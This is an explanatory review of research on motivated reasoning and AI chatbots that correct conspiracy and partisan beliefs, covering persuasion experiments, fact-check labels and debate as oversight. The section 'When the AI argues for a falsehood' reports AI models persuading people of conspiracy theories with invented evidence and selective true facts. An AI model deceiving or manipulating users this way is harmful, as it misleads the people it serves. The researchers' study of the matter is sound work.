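*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses a test based on ordinary political information. Under Bayes' theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so the order of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose a voter starts at even odds on a ballot proposition. Her party's endorsement multiplies the odds by 3, and a good argument against the proposition halves them. She ends at 1.5, or 60 percent, whichever comes first. But if seeing the endorsement first makes her ignore the argument, she ends at 3, or 75 percent.

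In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real propositions. Each had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. The endorsement had no more influence when it came first, so the researchers found no sign that it distorted how people read the arguments. People seem to have used the party label as information about whether they would like the policy, though in the usual sort of experiment its effect would have looked like tribal loyalty. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* fits this reading. In its two large experiments, information about a policy reduced the influence of party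 labels, while thinking harder did not.

The second study left out the parties and asked participants to write an argument for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 percent.

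This result is worrying for chatbots because a person who types out a defence of the 40 percent figure is acting as an advocate. She might take the correction better if she only had to read it. The first study, however, is less reassuring than it looks. Its proposition had prominent backers in both parties, so supporting it was unlikely to signal membership in either, and participants could weigh the arguments without risking much.

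### What a good record could do for an AI

If distrust is the cause, an AI that proves its accuracy should become more persuasive. Suppose the second person in the table learns that the AI endorsed only 10 of 100 false claims about guns in a fair test. He should lower his estimate of how often the AI endorses false claims from 80 percent to about 10, which raises his likelihood ratio from 1.125 to 9 and his belief from 22 to 69 percent.

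When motive causes resistance, a source's track record can still make a difference, except with one kind of motive. The table below adds a person who is like the second, except that his motive halves the odds he gives to any unwelcome conclusion.

| | Belief without a record | Belief with a good record |
|---|---|---|
| No motive | 22% | 69% |
| Motive halves the odds | 12% | 53% |

The record helps convince both of them, though the second ends up less convinced. It would fail completely with him only if his motive also determined how he judged the record, for instance if he decided the test was rigged because he disliked what the AI said about guns. Kahan's account implies something close to this, since excellent credentials did little to help the fictional author, and Khanna and Sood's participants similarly shifted their bias to judgments of credibility. A useful experiment would therefore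 randomly vary an AI's stated accuracy and check whether people who dislike its answer respond to the record as much as people who like it. One study of an AI fact-checker on gun control has varied stated accuracy.

In Manghi's experiment, participants had no track record by which to judge an AI. In Rome, 76 people judged whether short news items were true. In the last of three rounds, they also saw a probability from an AI system. They did not know it was xAI's Grok and were told nothing about its accuracy. The AI did not improve their judgement. They were right 80 percent of the time with it and 84 percent in the round before, a difference that could be chance. Their mistakes were also more closely related to their politics than in the first round. Manghi scored each item from −1 to 1 according to how strongly a participant's views pushed towards the wrong answer. Each one-point increase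 in this score was associated with an error rate 6 percentage points higher in the first round and 15 points higher in the round with the AI.

When the AI's probability was between 35 and 65 percent, people made many more mistakes, whether or not the item suited their politics. We would expect this even without a political motive, since a probability near 50 percent helps little, and the items Grok rated near 50 percent may also have been harder for people. Manghi says that the design cannot identify motivated reasoning. The rounds came in a fixed order and used different news items, so the AI may not have caused the increase in political errors.

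A record would also have to cover the right subject. Someone who thinks a chatbot is honest about recipes but slanted about guns will learn nothing from its score on recipes. People would then have to trust whoever ran the test. Druckman and McGrath advise communicators to find out what kind of evidence their audience already believes, which for some people will not be a scientific study. A chatbot could apply this advice by citing a gun-rights organisation that accepts the 13 percent figure, if there is one.

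### When a person should distrust an AI

People are sometimes right to ignore an AI's word. In consultancy, where an AI argues for an assigned answer, it would sound just as confident if that answer were wrong. Its confidence is therefore not evidence for the answer (the likelihood ratio is 1), and the judge should count only arguments they can check. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who gave up a correct answer about COVID-19 trusted the AI's confidence too much.

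If an AI overstated the evidence by flatly calling the 2.5 million figure false, the gun-rights supporter would also be right to trust its next answer about guns a little less.

If people distrust an AI because they think it leans to one side, however, reasonable distrust should depend on which side its answer helps. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot favours gun control. She expects it to endorse a claim that helps gun control 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 60 percent if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. She expects it to endorse a claim that hurts gun control 50 percent of the time if true and only 5 percent if false, a ratio of 10. If she starts out 20 percent confident in a claim, the chatbot's endorsement should raise her confidence to 28 percent in the first case and 71 percent in the second. A gun-control supporter who thinks chatbots lean left therefore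 has an unusually good reason to believe one that tells her the 40 percent figure is wrong. If she dismisses that answer and cites the chatbot's left-wing bias, that bias cannot be her real reason.

An unwelcome answer can reasonably lower a person's opinion of the source, but it should usually change his mind a little as well. In the example of the doubtful expert, before the author spoke, the reader gave the claim a 10 percent chance of being true and thought there was an even chance that the author was a real expert. The author's word therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, so the reader's belief in the claim should rise to about 21 percent even as he comes to trust the author less. The Trump supporters who read the fact-check on crime both lowered their opinion of the source and changed their minds a little, as people with honest doubts about a source would.

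## How far AI corrections change beliefs tied to identity

An AI can answer each person's own reasons for a belief, which a printed fact-check cannot. The best-known test of whether this helps is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024). The researchers chose conspiracy theories because many psychologists thought that evidence hardly affected people who believed them. They suspected that earlier corrections had failed because a standard text couldn't address every believer's reasons.

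### A conversation in three rounds

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence they saw for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised this in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely the sentence was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people who gave it at least 50. They randomly assigned some of these believers to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had the person's reasons and rating and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. The control group talked to the same AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

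Belief fell by about 20 percent among people who discussed their theory and hardly moved in the control group. The fall is relative, so someone who started at 80 would typically finish at about 64 and still think the theory was probably true. But in the first of the two main experiments, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

The researchers contacted the participants in that experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that their beliefs had not changed significantly since the conversation ended. Even if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been about 13 points. But the British fact-check on migration and the health service had lost its effect after about two weeks. One reason may be that politicians keep repeating campaign claims, while someone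 who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked may not hear the claim again for months.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief did not fall, but there were too few of them to say much about how people respond when the AI argues against the truth.

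### The correction to the study

In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern, a warning to readers that a journal is looking into a paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes two problems that the researchers had reported to the journal. Their analysis code had not screened participants as the paper described, and an error in merging code had put extra rows in the public dataset, so others had trouble reproducing some of the published values.

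Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on 29 September 2026. The screened samples now contain 2,094 people, with 748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and 2,044 of them rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original paper reported 2,190 participants. The main result is still a fall in belief of about 20 percent that lasts for two months. The original paper's detailed figures, including the 27 percent who ended with a belief rating below 50 and the results for particular theories, may have changed slightly.

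These mistakes in handling the data give little reason to doubt the finding. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan and his students also independently reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

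### Which parts of the conversation mattered

The conversations may have worked because of the evidence in them, or because participants thought a machine was neutral, enjoyed a friendly exchange, or gave in to very long answers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by randomly assigning 1,290 American believers to eight versions of the conversation, each changing one feature of the standard version.

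| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short answers | Roughly halved the length of the AI's answers | 13.8 |
| Open persuasion | Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Told participants they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
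| General statement | Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants listed their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In that version, the AI said the theory was false and then relied on stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the other features may still matter a little.

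In a second experiment with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message that addressed the person's reasons, and by 1.4 after a conversation about something else. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require back-and-forth. Short answers worked at least as well as long ones, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the sheer quantity of text, as Diana Mutz suggested it might with long messages.

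This is good evidence that people often keep false beliefs because nobody has given them a good answer to their own reasons. It doesn't refute Kahan, who expects resistance only on the few subjects where a belief shows which group a person belongs to.

### Whether a conspiracy theory is a badge of membership

Many conspiracy theories are not badges in Kahan's sense. A woman who thinks the CIA killed President Kennedy can usually change her mind without upsetting her party, her church or her colleagues. Other theories are much closer to being badges. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes doubt about elections as a core part of what it means to be a Republican. The average effect across all the theories participants named could therefore be larger than the effect on theories tied to identity.

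The 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues give some evidence that AI corrections work less well on beliefs tied to identity. The more important a theory was to a participant's view of the world, the less the AI conversation reduced belief in it. At the highest level of importance, the conversation lowered belief by about 6 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 12 to 17 points for participants as a whole. It still worked on political subjects, lowering belief by 10.6 points more than the control among people who had named fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points more among those who had named a theory about COVID-19. Participants' political orientation made no consistent difference.

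In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants whether their friends and relatives had said they agreed with the theory. This is about as close as these studies get to measuring the group's views. Relative to the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points overall, but by 7.3 points in the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives agreed most. It lowered belief by 9.8 points when the theory was very important to the person and by 14.7 points when it was less important. The effect was also 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats.

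None of these differences was statistically reliable, and the researchers reasonably conclude that the conversation works even on beliefs that a person's friends share. But all three differences are in the direction Kahan would predict, and the experiment was too small to rule out that the effect is a third or even a half smaller when a group supports the belief.

Agreement among friends is also a poor measure of what a person would lose by dissenting. If a man's friends all believe the government is hiding aliens, they may enjoy arguing with him when he changes his mind, but someone who says at a political party meeting that the 2020 election was fair may not be invited again. None of these studies included a question about what would happen if participants told their friends they had changed their minds.

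### Antisemitic theories and attacks on political figures

Some follow-up studies chose beliefs more strongly connected to a group. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories with 1,224 adults, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers expected a hard test because such beliefs can be closely tied to religious, ethnic and ideological identities, and because prejudice against Jews may be what makes the theories attractive. Short conversations with the AI nevertheless reduced belief in them, which counts against the idea that a connection to identity makes a belief immune to evidence. However, a person can hold an antisemitic theory without belonging to any group that expects it, so the average result can't show how the conversations affected people whose groups do expect it.

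*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Within a week, about one American in eight believed that Democratic operatives had planned the attack, a theory that suits Republicans, and about one in nine believed that it was staged, which suits Democrats. The researchers recruited 789 adults, 472 of whom held some conspiratorial view of the shooting. Some discussed their view with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, some debated cats and dogs with it, and some read a list of 15 facts with citations from news organisations including Fox News and CNN.

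The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,042 believers in September 2025, about a week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated. The results were very similar.

| | Extra fall compared with the cats-and-dogs group | Extra fall compared with the fact list |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump, 2024 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Killing of Kirk, 2025 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

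Republicans began with stronger conspiracy beliefs in both experiments, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the conversation worked better for one party than the other. A list of accurate facts did very little by itself. The tailored conversation clearly did better than the generic text. This helps answer whether tailoring makes a message more effective, which Coppock's experiments left open because most of them gave everyone the same message.

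The effects were smaller than for older theories, perhaps because the AI had less information. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini more often told people that the facts were still unclear and to wait for reliable reports. Its knowledge could also be out of date. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly told participants that nobody had murdered him.

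These theories were also only a few days old. The researchers suggest that people's views had not yet hardened, and the parties had probably had little time to make believing or rejecting the theories a sign of loyalty. Even a large effect would therefore be weak evidence that AI can change beliefs about a claim that party leaders have repeated for years.

The conversations may have made some people more cautious about later events. When police found a gunman on Trump's property two months after the first attack, people who had discussed the first attack with the AI had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

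### Republicans and the 2020 election

The claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election is a much better test, since Trump and other leading Republicans had repeated it for years. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had an AI discuss claims of election fraud with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed them, before the 2024 election. The comparison group in the first experiment talked to an AI that insisted the claim was false without giving reasons, and the one in the second debated cats and dogs.

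The evidence-based conversation weakened people's beliefs slightly. In the first experiment, people's estimate of the chance that fraud had changed the result fell 3.7 points more after this conversation than after the flat denial. In the second, people's confidence in their own specific claim fell 4.4 points more than after the conversation about pets, but they were still about 80 percent sure of it. The effects were only 2 to 3 points in the sample the researchers had specified in advance.

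These falls are well below the 10.6-point fall among people who had named election fraud in the 2024 *Science* paper. One reason may be that Hopkins and colleagues used a survey company, Lucid, whose respondents tend to pay less attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because Costello and colleagues had found an 11-point effect in a separate Lucid sample discussing a range of conspiracy theories. The claim may also have become more important to the group. By the second experiment, Trump was running against Kamala Harris and telling his supporters that the last election had been stolen. This would fit Kahan's account, but the two projects differed in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

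*Dialogues on Democracy* reports that the people who had been most convinced of the fraud changed their minds the most, which fits Kahan's account less well. Their belief had more room to drop, but if they were also the most loyal Republicans, one would expect their loyalty to have limited the change.

Discussing the evidence also did not make Republicans in the first experiment more confident that officials would count the votes fairly in 2024. A person can evidently become somewhat less convinced of a claim about 2020 and still expect cheating in the next election.

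Giving people more evidence may make corrections more effective. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* tested an intensive fact-based training on 871 Republicans. The training raised their trust in past and future elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. In the first experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, the AI conversation had effects of only 0.12 for the 2020 result and 0.22 for people's own claims. The training worked about equally well on highly engaged Republicans, and its effects were still present two weeks later.

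This is the strongest evidence here that facts can change a belief that a party treats as its own. But the follow-up took place after Trump won the 2024 election. By then, Republicans who said American elections were fair were no longer contradicting their party's leader about the most recent one, which may have made the new belief easier to keep.

### A one-shot correction on gun control

The results for gun control are less encouraging. In two studies published in *PLOS ONE* in February 2026, Amaddio and colleagues gave people a single automated correction on the subject. People's prior beliefs shaped their responses, but less so when the researchers described the automated checker as 97 percent accurate.

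Prior beliefs would affect how people respond to corrections even if everyone followed Bayes' theorem, so not all of their influence is resistance. Suppose a checker says that a claim about guns is false. One person already thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is false, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. If the checker is right 60 percent of the time, whether claims are true or false, its verdict should multiply each person's odds that the claim is false by 60/40, or 1.5. That would raise the first person's estimate to about 86 percent and the second's to about 27 percent. If the checker is right 97 percent of the time, the multiplier is 97/3, or about 32, and the estimates would rise to about 99 and 89 percent.

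| Stated accuracy | Sceptic, before and after | Believer, before and after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% → 86% | 20% → 27% | 58 points |
| 97% | 80% → 99% | 20% → 89% | 10 points |

Neither person in this example is protecting an identity. They start 60 points apart, and a very good source brings them close together, while a weak one leaves them almost as far apart as before. Amaddio and colleagues found the same general pattern, so at least part of what looks like stubbornness about guns may be reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar checker. Their result also suggests that people don't always dismiss a source's record when they dislike its answer, despite what Kahan's experiment on experts might imply.

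The table also shows that even a firm believer should end up doubting the claim if they believe the 97 percent figure and have no other motive. Someone who accepts that the checker is nearly always right but barely changes their mind about guns is resisting for some other reason. For a stronger test, researchers would therefore need to ask people how accurate they think the checker is on guns in particular.

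Length alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with the conspiracy experiments, because a single message in *Just the Facts* had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect. But that message addressed the recipient's own reasons. To find out whether beliefs about gun control are harder to change or the correction was weaker, researchers would have to give the same kind of tailored answer to people with beliefs about guns and to people with beliefs about, say, the moon landing.

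### Who takes part

Most participants in these studies were Americans who answer online surveys for money. They had agreed to read and write for up to half an hour, and the researchers removed those who weren't paying attention. Costello and colleagues note that people signed up for the *Just the Facts* experiments without knowing the topic was conspiracy theories, so the topic didn't affect who signed up. But the participants were better educated than Americans in general (56 percent had a degree, against 36 percent of adults aged 25 and over) and less religious (45 percent were Christian, against 62 percent).

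Some people also left when the AI began to argue with them. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the conversation about the attack, 3 quit the one about pets, and nobody quit the fact list. The effect remained when Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as having kept their original belief. Under harsher assumptions about who had left, the conversation about the attack still did better than the one about pets, but its advantage over the fact list became uncertain.

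People who drop out of a chat with an AI are not necessarily protecting a belief. In the first election experiment, 15 percent of those in the evidence-based chat dropped out, compared with 7 percent of those who chatted with the AI that flatly denied their claim, which looks like avoidance of unwelcome facts. But in the second experiment, the dropout rate was about 15 percent for the chat about cats and dogs and 14 percent for the one about evidence, so many people may leave because they get tired of typing.

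A larger obstacle to correcting the public is that committed believers have to start the conversation. Costello and colleagues (2024) doubted that many would, and they didn't study people active in conspiracy groups. This matters less for debate as an oversight method, because the developer recruits the judges and pays them to listen. A paid survey participant who reads three long answers from an AI is in much the same position as a paid judge, except that the judge also hears someone argue back.

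### When the AI argues for a falsehood

A method that persuades people with what look like facts might work just as well when the claims are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. The researchers chose uncertain people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two effects hard to compare fairly. Afterwards, they told participants if the AI had deceived them and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims.

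In the first experiment, the AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In the third, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they allowed newer models to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
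|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

The AI moved people towards the falsehood about as easily as towards the truth unless the researchers required it to be truthful. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. But GPT-5.2, a newer model, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and participants' belief in it fell by 14 points.

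Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its power to mislead by about two thirds and left its power to correct almost unchanged. Sometimes it tried to support the conspiracy theory with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. But it could still mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so checking every statement may not be enough to reach the right conclusion. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 5 points when GPT-4o was told to be truthful, and by 11 or 12 points in the other two GPT-4o experiments.

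Other persuasion experiments have found similar effects. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that before the 2024 election, chatbots arguing for the opposing candidate moved some Harris voters towards Trump and some Trump voters towards Harris. In a related study, the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information, but also the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on both studies, explains that a chatbot pressed to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. Limiting what information the AI may use can help. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people around the same election, in which a personalised AI designed to retrieve accurate information moved participants' beliefs towards the truth.

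Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between participants' politics and how much the AI changed their beliefs. But their participants were unsure of the conspiracy theory at the start, and people are rarely unsure about beliefs their group demands. An AI that defends such a belief might persuade people more easily than one that attacks it, because they would want it to be right, but these experiments can't settle whether that happens.

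People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, even though private belief had risen by more than 20. Participants were more willing to repeat the correction than the conspiracy theory, which one might not expect if they worried only about contradicting their friends. However, the posts were hypothetical, and few of the theories were likely to be markers of group identity.

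The later corrections also worked. In the first experiment, the second conversation lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than at the start. This is encouraging for debate, where an opponent's job is to expose false claims. But the researchers had also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the first AI had no chance to reply. In a debate, the judge gets no such warning, and the dishonest side keeps arguing.

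## Whether it matters who delivers the correction

Most participants in these conversations knew they were talking to an AI, and few had a particular reason to think it supported the other party. That may be part of why it persuaded them, since people might think of an AI as neutral. Or they might respond only to its evidence, in which case a human who gave the same answers would persuade them just as well. They might also listen to an AI only until they hear that it favours the other side. Experiments on human messengers give some idea of how much the messenger's identity can matter.

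### Advocates with visible values

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the messenger matters in a dispute over the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Health officials recommended the vaccine for all American girls aged 11 or 12, and women's groups and traditional religious groups were fighting over whether schools should require it. In 2007, the researchers asked 1,538 American adults to rate the vaccine's risks and benefits. Some read nothing first. Others read one paragraph in favour of vaccinating all girls and one against, both from unnamed experts. Most read the same two paragraphs under photographs of two fictional professors.

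All the professors were white men, and people could guess their values only from their faces and the titles of their books. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *People Before Profit!* and a book about sexism, racism and homophobia. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random, so the professor credited with *The War on American Manhood* sometimes argued for the vaccine.

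The table shows how much risk the two groups saw, from 1 to 4.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each group's own kind of expert on the expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each group's own kind of expert on the unexpected side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

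The arguments were identical in the last three rows, but the gap was about five times as wide when the experts took the expected sides as when they swapped. If the same is true of the gun debate, a gun-control supporter should accept the correction to the 40 percent figure much more readily from a gun-control campaigner than from a gun-rights lobbyist.

But about half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians becoming more worried about a vaccine that regulators had approved as safe, so the swap did not make both groups more accurate. The figures are also estimates from a statistical model that assumes sharing an advocate's values affects everyone equally. And people may have responded reasonably, since an expert who argues against his own side's usual position has presumably found the evidence hard to dismiss.

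### Corrections from the other party

The HPV study presented a debate but did not tell participants they were wrong. Diego Reinero and his co-authors tested corrections in three experiments with 1,217 people. According to Nieman Lab, participants saw a tweet containing misinformation and rated how much they believed it, then rated it again after seeing a second tweet that corrected it. The researchers varied whether the tweets seemed to come from famous politicians, obscure ones, ordinary users with a visible party loyalty or neutral sources.

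On average, corrections reduced belief in the misinformation. On a 100-point scale, it fell by 3.7 points in the experiment with famous politicians, 9.3 points with obscure ones and 5.9 points with ordinary users. But only about half of the participants moved towards the truth. About a quarter did not move, and another quarter believed the misinformation more than before. Such an increase was 52 percent more likely when the correction came from the other party.

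This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because people who rate the same claim twice seldom give the same answer. Suppose these random changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a correction lowers belief by an average of 8 points if it comes from a person's own party and 5 if it comes from the other. About 21 percent of people would then rate the claim higher after hearing from their own party, and about 31 percent after hearing from the other. The second group is nearly 50 percent larger, although neither correction pushed anyone away from the truth. The result does suggest that corrections from opponents work less well.

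The experiment with famous politicians produced the largest difference, with backfire 93 percent more likely after a correction from the other party. But Republicans always corrected Democrats, and Democrats always corrected Republicans. Anyone who heard a correction from the other party was therefore also hearing that a politician from their own party was wrong, which would have been unwelcome from any messenger. The other two experiments avoided this problem by having each kind of messenger correct each kind of claim.

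Annie Duke, one of Reinero's co-authors, concludes in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that corrections work best when they come from members of a person's own party, but that it is hard to get those members to make them. Few politicians want to tell their own supporters that a useful claim is false.

### Fact-checkers with a declared side

People may listen more to a fact-checker who favors the other party than to a politician from that party, who has an obvious interest in calling a claim false. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed 216 Americans twelve political headlines, six of them fake. One group saw the fake headlines with a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker", another saw the same warning from a "Red Fact-Checker", and a third saw no warnings. The researchers had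 explained that the blue one leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false, and that the red one did the reverse, and they checked that participants understood this.

These are the average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 7, that people gave to fake headlines that suited their own side.

| | No warning | Warning from own side | Warning from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 3.77 | 2.46 | 2.37 |
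| Conservatives | 4.71 | 2.87 | 3.19 |

Warnings from a declared opponent worked, and none backfired. Conservatives' ratings fell about a sixth less when the warning came from the blue fact-checker than when it came from the red one. With only 30 to 38 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the study could also have missed a larger one. The study shows that a correction can work despite a known bias, but it is too small to show that bias makes no difference.

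There was also a hint of the pattern from the HPV study. When a fake headline favoured liberals, conservatives rated it 1.73 if the liberal fact-checker had called it false and 2.45 if nobody had. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may find a source more objective when it criticises its own side.

### Whether people hear AI as neutral

An AI has no party membership and doesn't vote, so partisans might have less reason to suspect it. Several earlier experiments support this. In *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) showed people fact-checks about COVID-19 labeled as coming from human experts, an AI or a consensus of users. People tend to find a fact-check more credible when it helps their own party. This bias was smaller when the label named an AI or other users than when it named human experts.

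Myojung Chung and colleagues found much the same in a study of 645 Americans, who read a post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans and then a correction. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party of a false accusation. Labels attributing the correction to an AI or a crowd reduced this bias, but it was still evident when the label named human experts, alone or working with an AI. Moon and Kahlor (2025) report in *Fact-checking in the age of AI* that an AI label also made people's willingness to accept a fact-check depend less on their party.

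However, an AI label can narrow the partisan gap without increasing trust among people who dislike the verdict. Suppose people rate human experts' credibility at 6 out of 7 when they like the verdict and 4 when they dislike it, and rate an AI at 4.5 and 4. The gap shrinks from 2 points to half a point, but only because people who like the verdict trust the AI less than the experts. Something like this may have happened in Chung's experiment, where people found human experts the most trustworthy source overall. Most of this evidence also concerns how credible people found the message, and people can rate a message poorly and still change their minds.

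A more recent experiment, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), analysed the behaviour of 1,209 Republicans on a simulated social media feed. Fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and some posts carried a fact-check label. Participants reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5 percent of the posts without a label, and labels lowered this by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more reliably than any other kind, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

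The changes are small, but the comparison with independent fact-checkers matters because American conservatives have often accused fact-checkers of bias. A 2020 study found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. If both results are right, the public's opinion of AI changed within about five years, and it could change again.

### Whether only the content counts

If an AI persuades people because they think machines are neutral, it should persuade them less when they think it is human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Each participant discussed a belief with GPT-4o, much as in the original AI dialogue study. About half held a conspiracy theory, and the rest held another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. The researchers told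 some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also made the AI write in a more human style for some people in each group.

Neither change made a detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, whatever participants thought they were talking to. The researchers had not said outright that the expert was human, but 45 percent of the people in that group later described it in a way that showed they thought it was. Another 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

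Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts are what persuade people, and that a human who could present the same evidence as calmly would do equally well. This is convincing within the limits of the experiment, which compared two messengers that people had no particular reason to distrust. People may still reject the same evidence from a source they distrust.

A later study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that the label mattered a good deal. The researchers recruited people in the United States and Britain who had a negative view of the COVID-19 vaccine, and analysed 554 of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each person believed. Some people knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the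 human identities believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

The researchers expected the AI label to make the corrections more effective, but belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. This is strong evidence against the idea that everyone sees AI as impartial.

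It is less clear that the label caused the whole difference. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the otherwise eligible people given the human label. They had no reason to exclude equally suspicious people from the AI group. If the 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall with the human label would have been about 9 points, compared with 7 with the AI label. That is a harsh assumption, since people who see through a deception can still learn from the conversation. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, but those similarities don't rule out an effect of suspicion, the trait that matters here.

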